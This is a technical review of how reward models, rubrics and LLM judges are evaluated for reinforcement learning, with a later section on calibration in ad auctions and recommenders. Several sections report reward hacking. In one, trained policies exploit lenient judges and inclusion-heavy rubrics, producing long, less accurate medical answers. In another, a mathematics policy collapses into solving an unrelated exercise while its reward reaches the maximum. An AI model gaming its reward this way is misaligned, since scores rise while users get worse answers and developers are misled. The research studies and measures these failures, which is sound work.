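For medical advice or essays, no program can check the answer. Developers instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "identifies the likely diagnosis". A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is usually the met criteria's share of the total weight. Ten criteria of equal weight allow eleven scores, compared with two for a pass-or-fail check.

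Zhang and colleagues proved that errors among the highest scores do the most damage under strong optimization. They also tested whether rubrics could reduce those errors. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from each prompt alone, then compared two answers and revised the rubric to capture their differences. For one medical prompt, it added a criterion that the response should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which separated two great answers that had tied.

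"Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers repeatedly revised two more sets of rubrics using great pairs, one of them with answers from a wider range of strong models. They used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model from the same family. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better.

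| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Ranking accuracy, strong answers | Ranking accuracy, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
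| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because only the quality of the answers changed. The great pair improved ranking among strong answers but not among weak ones, and it produced a better policy in all three domains. The gains were 3 to 4 points, except on a second set of general prompts, where the gain was only 0.3 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so no single result is decisive. The last two rows have larger gains, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test four good pairs, and some of the improvement may come from revising the rubric more often.

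In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with one pair peaked early and declined quickly. With repeated revision on diverse great answers, the decline came much later. This fits the theorem, but the ranking figures don't show what kind of error the revisions fixed. The researchers counted ties as errors, which is how accuracy could be below 50%. The new criteria may have separated answers that used to tie, as in the imaging example, or reordered answers that had been ranked wrongly.

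GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates can't expose errors in GPT-4.1's own judgment, a limitation they share with gold-model experiments. Scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the last version, but HealthBench also grades with rubrics, in its case written by physicians.

### Judges that give credit too easily

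A rubric adds information only if the judge applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how many of the criteria that the training judge newly counted as satisfied were rejected by all three panel models, weighting each criterion as in the rubric.

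With the weak judge, this share of false credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge wrongly credited criteria about two to four times as often as the strong one on answers from the untrained policy, but gave about seven times as much false credit during training. The judges' error rates before training therefore understated the difference between them.

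Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related but different point. Every extra criterion gives the policy another chance to benefit from such a mistake.

### Criteria that reward inclusion

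A better judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

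Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics measure. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 9% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly. The evidence is correlational, though, and each configuration had only one training run.

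HealthBench also gives about 76% of its weight to inclusion criteria. This may be why the policy's HealthBench score kept rising in that run, even as judges without a rubric came to prefer the untrained policy. The HealthBench gains that Zhang and colleagues report could hide a similar problem.

### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation, that the usual weighted sum lets a response make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. They scored coverage on HealthBench criteria specific to each case, and appropriateness on separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, about whether the response makes the right decision for the user. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

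One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's answer was over 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text.

The incentive was visible before any training. Editing the untrained model's answers to mention a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

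They then changed how the reward combined the criteria. One version sorted the original criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. Another had the judge read the whole list and give one overall score. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
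|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of the original criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Suppose three criteria have equal weight. In a weighted sum, meeting one of them always adds one share of the reward. If the three are grouped, meeting one adds three shares, but only if the answer also meets the other two. When the other two each hold with an independent probability of 0.2, meeting the third adds an average of 0.12 shares, and when that probability is 0.9, it adds 2.43. Grouping therefore removes most of the reward for isolated easy points and increases the reward for finishing a nearly complete part of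 the answer.

With the wording unchanged, grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using one overall score recovered slightly more. Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy close to its starting point. How the reward combines the criteria is therefore part of the cause, but every trained policy in the table is still far less appropriate than the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so adding material can raise the total. Its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

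Using a single group makes the reward much coarser. In about two thirds of the sampled sets, every answer received the same reward. Appropriateness was still as good as with several groups, and coverage was only slightly lower. In this experiment, losing most of the signal did far less harm than using the detailed but misleading sum.

The results vary by subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. Mentioning an item without analyzing it earned no detectable reward in writing or in science, where criteria often require a derivation. But in every subject, the rubrics rewarded relevant material that nobody had asked for. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3 points, while ProRubric's rewritten requirements recovered 7.5.

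Judging without a rubric is also an imperfect test. In medicine, two judges from different companies, both working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In science, one judge preferred it in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. The evidence that rubric training made answers worse is much stronger in medicine than in science.

### Grading only the correct answers

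Tan and colleagues tested a more detailed reward on mathematics problems, where a reliable check was available. A judge scored the reasoning in each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. When this score was the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% by step 300, and then the answers grew much longer. Soon after step 600, accuracy collapsed to 2.4%, but the reward eventually reached its maximum. On one hard problem, all three sampled answers began correctly but switched to the same unrelated vector exercise, solved it neatly and gave its solution as the final answer.

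The judge had looked reliable on the base model's answers. It agreed with the majority of three human graders on 94.6% of the correct answers, and at each score level it was within 0.05 of the average human score. But its overall agreement of 91.2% implies that it agreed on only about 85% of the wrong answers. The researchers think the collapse began with long, wrong answers that earned some credit, so the judge's accuracy on correct answers did little to prevent it.

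PAPO uses the check to separate right answers from wrong ones and the rubric only to compare correct answers with each other. It calculates a GRPO advantage for each signal and adds the two. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the judge gives two of these a 1 and two a 0.5. The check contributes +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The rubric adds +1 for each answer in the better pair and −1 for each in the other pair. The totals are 2, 0 and −1, so impressive-looking reasoning can't raise a wrong answer's total. If all eight answers are correct, the rubric still provides a signal.

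To find out whether any additional differences would help, Tan and colleagues replaced the rubric score with random numbers or with the length of the answer. These are the accuracies on OlympiadBench in matched runs:

| What distinguishes correct answers | Peak | Step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (check only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Rubric score | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
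| Random score, five levels | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length of the answer | 47.0% | 40.5% |

Random scores break ties without adding information, and they did worse than leaving the ties alone. Length seems to have carried some information at first, but the policy could keep writing longer responses without reasoning any better. The rubric helped because its scores were related to the quality of the reasoning and the check had blocked the easiest way to exploit them. Accuracy rose further, from 51.3% to 54.7%, when Tan and colleagues moved to a five-level rubric and a larger judge at the same time, so the gain may come from the better judge rather than the finer scale. PAPO also needs a reliable way to identify correct answers, which is rarely available for medical advice or essays.

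## Comparisons across existing reward models

Developers often use an existing reward model, which they usually choose by its ranking accuracy on a benchmark. Training a policy against every candidate would be a better test, but it takes far more compute. A few research groups have done this for small sets of reward models to find out which low-compute measurements predict how the trained policies turn out.

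### Ranking accuracy as a predictor

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. They measured success as the fraction of the possible improvement that optimization achieved:

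(true reward after optimizing the reward model − starting true reward) / (true reward after optimizing the true reward itself − starting true reward)

Ranking accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, mainly because reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would. The set-up also favored ranking accuracy because the reward models differed only in the amount of label noise, while those from different developers also differ in size, starting model and training data.

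Ranking accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the test paired middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO, which ran without a KL penalty, when it paired very good answers with middling ones. This fits the theory that strong optimization makes errors among the highest scores the most harmful. Testing on the policy's own answers didn't reliably make accuracy more predictive. It lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

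### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) presents a harder benchmark built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, a reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It also tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones, so a model gets credit for sharpness only when it separates right answers from wrong ones.

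Researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores correlated with their results on these tests at 0.87. With that many models, sampling error is small (the 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91). But the researchers used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate the answers, because stronger policies gave mostly correct answers that differed too little for the choice among them to matter much.

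For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the same family, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
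| Two from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.72 with PPO results. Without the three models that the researchers deliberately made bad, it is −0.72. The correlation with best-of-16 results also falls, but only from 0.92 to 0.66. So the benchmark can identify a terrible reward model for PPO, but choosing the top scorer among the decent ones would have been a mistake here.

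Part of the reason is that PPO results level off. The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. This is probably partly because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from runs with various settings, so a reward model that led to overoptimization soon after a good peak would look as good as one that never did.

The reward model's lineage also matters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model and differ only in later training, yet reward models built on the Llama version barely improved the Tulu policy. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. These reward models were also the best of the 17 at picking among the policy's answers, so they must have ranked its initial answers fairly well. They may have scored those answers too close together, which slowed training in the controlled experiments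 of Razin and colleagues, or they may have misjudged answers that appeared only during training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it included only three such reward models, all built from one starting model. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own family.

A benchmark can also fail because it tests the wrong skills. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tulu policy with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested it on cultural knowledge in many languages. Their own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%. GPT-4o helped write their benchmark and graded two of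 the three final tests, which may have inflated the 60% figure.

A close match isn't always enough, though. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its rank correlation with later performance was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, though still higher than those of the two benchmarks it was compared with. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they cover only six reward models. With six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

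### Ignoring harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used their theory of benign errors to adjust ranking accuracy. Their "harm-aware" version doesn't count a wrong order as an error when all the worse answers score below the policy's average, because such answers rarely gain probability. Suppose the average is 2 and a reward model gives the better answer 1 and the worse one 1.5. Only ordinary ranking accuracy counts this order as an error. If the worse answer scored 3, both versions would.

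The comparison covered four small language models, each trained against 13 reward models, with three runs per combination and ArmoRM as the true reward. The harm-aware version of ranking accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than the ordinary version did, and usually led to a better choice of reward model. But the correlations were below 0.4 for every policy, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.56 to be significant, so none of these is clearly different from zero. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

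The adjustment can also give a reward model undeserved credit. The test answers come from other models, so a reward model that overrates the policy's own style would score most of them below the policy's average. It would then get credit for comparisons between those answers regardless of how it ranked them.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that explain their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose ranking accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Each judge was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

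One study found that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In its example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is that the reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write lists instead of being sympathetic. The study measured this problem by having Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

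They then trained judges of two sizes, either on correct verdicts alone or on correct verdicts with sound reasons. The "fidelity score" in this table is the share of comparisons in which the judge got both the verdict and the reason right. The last column is the policy's average score on eight tests after training. Its average before training was 53.9.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score, HelpSteer3 | Policy after training |
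|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

On one benchmark, ranking accuracy correlated with the policy's performance at 0.366, and the fidelity score at 0.947. On the other two, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.382 and 0.220, and the fidelity score at 0.924 and 0.963.

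These correlations appear to come from only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. With a sample that small, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.366, and from about 0.7 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.947. Most of the contrast also depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation is 0.81 for ranking accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the explanations for the judges that were trained on reasons, so those judges may have improved in ways that neither measure captures.

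Lai and colleagues have good evidence that ranking accuracy can miss a serious fault, since it did not reveal the one in RRM-32B. They have much weaker evidence that fidelity predicts performance in general.

### Does calibration predict anything?

Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models tend to score higher on RewardBench 2. To measure calibration, they converted the scores of the four candidate answers into the probability that each is the best, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, give the first answer a probability of 61%.

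Their correlation could arise even if nobody had made any model's confidence more realistic. If two reward models are both about 90% confident in the answers they prefer, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 85%, the more accurate model is automatically better calibrated. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on training to future work.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing that effect. It describes reward models that read a coding agent's attempt to fix a software problem and estimate the probability that it succeeded. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking among attempts, raising the share of problems solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The first had about a third of the second's calibration error. In reinforcement learning, the first led to steady improvement, while the second led to a collapse.

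Shum and colleagues conclude that calibration is crucial for reinforcement learning. But the first reward model was also better at separating successes from failures, with an AUC 0.095 higher. Scoring failed attempts above successful ones could have caused the collapse even if the calibration errors did no harm.

Their experiments with training data show that calibration matters little for best-of-n, as theory predicts. Across five mixtures of successful and failed attempts, the reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.080 to 0.349, but the share of problems solved with best-of-32 ranged only from 60.2% to 62.0%. For a stronger coding agent, the mixture with the best result had an ECE of 0.299, more than twice the lowest ECE.

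*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares two rewards built on the same underlying model and measures their calibration during training, on 25,600 answers from the changing policy in each run. One had an ECE of 0.074 and the other 0.141. The better-calibrated reward was slightly low throughout, and its average never exceeded the policy's true success rate. Its better calibration only partly led to a better policy, because for some groups of answers neither reward provided much training signal.

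Each of these two comparisons involves two rewards. No study seems to have tested whether ECE predicts the results of training across a range of reward models, let alone with ranking accuracy and reward variance held fixed. Holding them fixed would be essential because they tend to change along with ECE. When Shum and colleagues increased their training data from 500 examples to 100,000, ECE fell to about a seventh of its initial value, and the scores also separated successes from failures more clearly.

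### Repairs that move the error elsewhere

Developers also use benchmarks to check whether they have repaired a reward model, for example by removing a preference for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can establish that a repair worked. A successful repair, one that shifts the policy to exploiting another flaw, and one that goes too far can all produce identical test results, even if the true reward of every test answer is known.

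Optimization can favor answers that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose two repaired reward models agree on every test answer. They disagree only about one kind of bad answer, which is missing from the test set and which the policy gives once in a thousand times before optimization. The first model scores it the same as the policy's other answers, and the second scores it one point higher. At the KL-regularized optimum with β = 0.1, the policy optimized against the second model gives the bad answer 96% of the time.

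A common correction for length bias makes the usual check even less informative. Developers estimate how much the score rises with length on the test answers, then subtract that amount from every score. The estimated effect of length on those answers is then zero by construction, but it can differ on the trained policy's answers, as can the effects of features that correlate with length.

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' tests. They trained with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened answers as intended. But the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed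 at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism could also contribute, since expressions of doubt make answers longer and the penalty directly rewards leaving them out.

The theorem also limits what the correlations across reward models can show. Even a high correlation describes only the reward models in the sample, and it may not hold once a developer changes a reward model to raise its score. When Lai and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone, its ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it scored 57.6 instead of 58.1. Training the larger judge on verdicts alone made its verdicts on HelpSteer3 more accurate but its reasons worse. The fidelity score could fail in the same way if developers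 trained judges to produce convincing explanations.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair by optimizing at least two policies against the repaired reward model and examining their answers. Developers should measure correctness and track changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. These tests can reveal side effects only on the features that developers track, and they give up much of the savings that made benchmarks attractive. None of the 30 published repair methods that the researchers reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

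## What deployed advertising, feed and chat systems show

Most ad auctions rank ads by bid times predicted click rate, so they use the size of each prediction as well as its rank. In a second-price auction, predictions also affect what advertisers pay, because the winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

Suppose ad A has a predicted click rate of 5% and a bid of $3 per click, and ad B has a predicted click rate of 4% and a bid of $2. A is worth 15 cents per showing and B is worth 8 cents, so A wins and pays 0.08/0.05 = $1.60 per click. If the model overestimates B's click rate as 6%, A still wins but pays $2.40 per click.

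If the model overestimated both click rates by the same factor, neither the winner nor the price would change. But many systems don't only compare ads with each other. *UGR* (2026) describes an e-commerce platform that adds an ad's value (click rate times bid) to a recommendation score, so inflated click rates would move ads up the list. Other systems show an ad only if its value passes a threshold. Some companies bid in outside auctions on behalf of advertisers. Fan and colleagues point out that these companies base their bids on the prediction, so an overestimate can lead them to overcharge their clients.

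### Training for order and calibration together

The standard way to train a click model is to penalize its prediction for each ad separately with the logarithmic score, which favors calibration. The alternative is to take a clicked ad and an unclicked ad from the same session and penalize the model unless the clicked one scores well above the other. This pairwise penalty depends only on the gap between the scores and has the same form as the Bradley-Terry penalty for reward models.

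Sheng, Yang and colleagues compared these methods on Alibaba's display ads in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (2022). They trained models on 1.8 billion ad showings from one day and tested them on 30 million from the next. They measured ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the clicked ad scored above an unclicked ad shown to the same user.

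| Training | Ranking accuracy | Predicted clicks ÷ actual clicks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ad separately | 66.42% | 1.12 | 0.0021 |
| Pairs only | 67.10% | 25.0 | 0.4517 |
| Sum of the two penalties | 66.73% | 1.13 | 0.0024 |
| Their method (JRC) | 67.05% | 1.10 | 0.0018 |

Training on pairs alone gave the best ranking of the four but useless click predictions. The last two columns imply that users clicked on about 1.9% of the ads, while the average prediction was about 47%. Because the click rate is so low, the other calibration errors look smaller than they are. An ECE of 0.0021, for example, corresponds here to overestimating clicks by 12%.

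JRC gives each ad two outputs, one for a click and one for no click. The predicted click rate depends on the difference between them, and the usual penalty keeps it calibrated. A second penalty compares each output across the ads in a session. JRC kept nearly all of the ranking improvement and had the lowest calibration error.

In a five-day live test in May 2022, JRC raised the click rate by 4.4% and revenue per thousand showings by 2.4%, compared with the model trained on each ad separately. Ranking and calibration both improved, so the test can't separate their effects. Ranking probably mattered more, since the overestimate of clicks fell only from 12% to 10% in the offline data.

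*A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024), which describes video search at Kuaishou, contains a flawed proof that the two penalties have different best solutions and that training for both therefore requires a compromise. The proof sets σ(score gap) equal to the probability that the first item gets a click and the second doesn't. But the pairwise penalty ignores pairs in which both items or neither get a click, so σ(score gap) should equal that probability among pairs with exactly one click.

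For example, suppose two items have independent click rates of 20% and 10%. Users click only the first item 18% of the time and only the second 8% of the time, so the pairwise penalty is lowest when σ(score gap) is 18/26, or 69%. The log-odds of the two click rates are −1.39 and −2.20, a gap of 0.81, and σ(0.81) is also 69%. Calibrated scores therefore minimize both penalties. Adding the same nonzero constant to both scores leaves the pairwise penalty unchanged but makes the scores miscalibrated.

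If clicks are independent, any trade-off between ranking and calibration comes from limited data, limited models or the details of training. Kuaishou's results fit this. Its system trains one network mainly to rank items and a second to convert the scores into click rates. Ranking accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 60.8% for training on each item separately, and expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same (0.0045 and 0.0047).

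Tencent and Google have also gained from adding a ranking penalty. *Ads Recommendation in a Collapsed and Entangled World* (2024) reports that the penalty raised the value of sales at Tencent by 0.57% in one ad placement and 1.08% in another, and reduced bias in the predictions. *On the Factory Floor* (2022) reports that it improved the accuracy of Google's search-ad model by 0.81%, and Google considers anything above 0.1% significant. But at Google the penalty biased the predicted click rates, so the system needed a strong correction.

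A simpler approach is to train for order first and calibrate afterward. Bajger, Dusek and colleagues did this at Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, in *MLPlatt* (2026). A second model converts the ranking model's score into a predicted click rate, using the search phrase and the user's device but no features of the item. Training penalizes this second model if a higher score leads to a lower click rate, so items in a list should keep their order. Its calibration error, measured separately for each device or country, was over 10% lower than that of other methods, with no loss of ranking quality. Spotify uses an even simpler correction that divides the log-odds by one constant for each prediction task. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) found that more complex methods gave similar calibration.

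These corrections preserve the order of the click rates, but they can still change who wins an auction because they change the sizes.

### The Microsoft trial

Somani and colleagues found in Microsoft's search advertising that filters between a model and an auction can make the model's scores less calibrated. The scores estimate the chance that an ad is relevant to a search. They checked the scores against relevance judgments instead of clicks so they could include ads that users never saw.

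They also tested a correction for 20 days on 5% of searches in two regions. The correction was an isotonic regression fitted to about 500,000 judged ads that had passed the system's filters in an earlier week. The table gives the ECE in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Stage | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the model | 156 | 185 |
| Before the auction, uncorrected | 784 | 809 |
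| Before the auction, corrected | 314 | 234 |
| Ads shown, uncorrected | 633 | 711 |
| Ads shown, corrected | 233 | 143 |

The model stayed the same, but filters between its output and the auction removed some candidates, and the remaining ads were less relevant than their scores implied. Near the top of the range, scores were 6 to 24 percentage points too high. On average they were 7.3 points too high in one region and 7.8 in the other. Using the covariance identity, Somani and colleagues traced 7.5 and 7.0 points of this to the filters keeping the less relevant ads among those with similar scores. Other effects slightly reduced the gap in the first region and added less than one point in the second. The calculation doesn't show why the filters favored less relevant ads.

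The correction reduced the error before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. It also had these effects on what users saw and did:

| Change | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Click rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Quick returns after a click | −1.2% | −2.4% |
| Revenue per thousand (RPM) | +0.2% | −0.1% |

Neither revenue change was statistically significant. The researchers treat quick returns as a sign of dissatisfaction and conclude that users saw fewer but more relevant ads, with no measurable loss of revenue. Searches were randomly assigned, so the correction caused these changes.

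It is less certain that calibration itself helped, because lowering inflated scores also makes a fixed quality threshold stricter. Raising the threshold without calibration would also have removed weak ads and probably raised the click rate, but the trial didn't include that comparison. The conclusion about revenue depends on what RPM measures. If it is revenue per thousand searches, total revenue held steady, but if it is revenue per thousand ads shown, total revenue fell along with coverage.

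Simulations on public data support the explanation for the miscalibration. In one, Somani and colleagues calibrated a click model on 16.5 million ad showings, then kept 10% of the ads based on a second model's predictions of purchases. When both models used the same features, selection shifted the average calibration gap by less than a percentage point. When the second model used information that the first did not, the gap shifted by about 7 percentage points, upward or downward depending on whether selection favored likely or unlikely buyers. Refitting the scores on the selected ads removed the shift.

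### Recalibration can chase a moving target

A correction fitted to the ads that were shown changes which ads are shown next, and that may make the correction wrong. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, proved that repeated recalibration can cycle forever. In their example, showing an ad costs 1, and the system shows every ad whose bid times predicted click rate is at least 1. One ad has a true click rate of 70% and a bid of 4, and another has a true click rate of 10% and a bid of 2. The model can't distinguish the two ads, so it predicts the same click rate for both.

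If the prediction is 0.7, the system shows both ads and observes an average click rate of 0.4, so recalibration lowers the prediction to 0.4. The second ad is then worth only 0.8, and the system stops showing it. The observed click rate rises to 0.7, and recalibration raises the prediction again. Every prediction that leads the system to show ads is miscalibrated for those ads.

Calibration can also conflict with the purpose of the auction. In this example, showing only the first ad is worth 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 1.8, while showing both is worth 1.0. The best policy therefore requires a prediction between 0.25 and 0.5, well below the click rate of the ad it shows.

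In another of their examples, recalibration settles down, but at a bad result. Take the version with 21 ads that share one prediction:

- one ad with a click rate of 50% and a bid of 2.0
- ten ads with a click rate of 100% and a bid of 1.9
- ten ads with a click rate of zero and a bid of 1.8

With a prediction of 0.54, the system shows the first 11 ads, for a total value of 9. Their observed click rate is 95%, so recalibration raises the prediction to 0.95. The system then shows all 21 ads, the total value drops to −1, and the observed click rate falls to 50%. Recalibration lowers the prediction to 0.5, and the system shows only the ad with a 50% click rate. The prediction is now perfectly calibrated, so it stops changing, but the total value is zero.

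Both examples are constructed rather than observed in a live system, and both rely on a model that gives the same score to very different ads. A model that could distinguish the ads would avoid both problems. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that calibrated predictions can also maximize value if bids and search queries contain no information about click rates beyond what the predictions capture. In both examples, the bids contain such information.

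The Microsoft correction is less exposed to this loop because it acts before the auction and uses judgments of ads that were never shown. Somani and colleagues say this weakens the loop but does not eliminate it, so they refit the correction periodically.

Old bids can also enter the scores through the training data. An ad may have appeared near the top of past lists because its advertiser bid high. *UGR* warns that a model trained on those lists can learn to give the ad a high recommendation score. The auction then adds the value of the current bid, so the advertiser's willingness to pay counts twice.

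### Calibration at the top of a recommendation list

Recommender systems have a similar problem, since users see only the few items with the highest scores. *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations* (Sato, 2024) used a dataset in which 1,411 users had each seen all 3,327 items, so no outcomes were missing. A standard calibration method achieved an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.001 over all items, but 0.070 over the top 20 items recommended to each user.

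The difference had two causes. Most items had predictions below 0.1, so the few with high predictions barely affected the overall average. Among items with middling predictions, the model underestimated those in users' top 20 and overestimated the rest, so the errors canceled out. The optimizer's curse could explain why the highest predictions in the top 20 were too high, but not why the middling ones were too low.

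Sato's remedy is to split the top 20 into four groups by rank and calibrate each one separately, giving higher ranks more weight. These are the errors for one recommender on a dataset of film ratings, in stars out of five:

| Calibration | ECE for the top 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 |
| Isotonic regression on all items | 0.177 |
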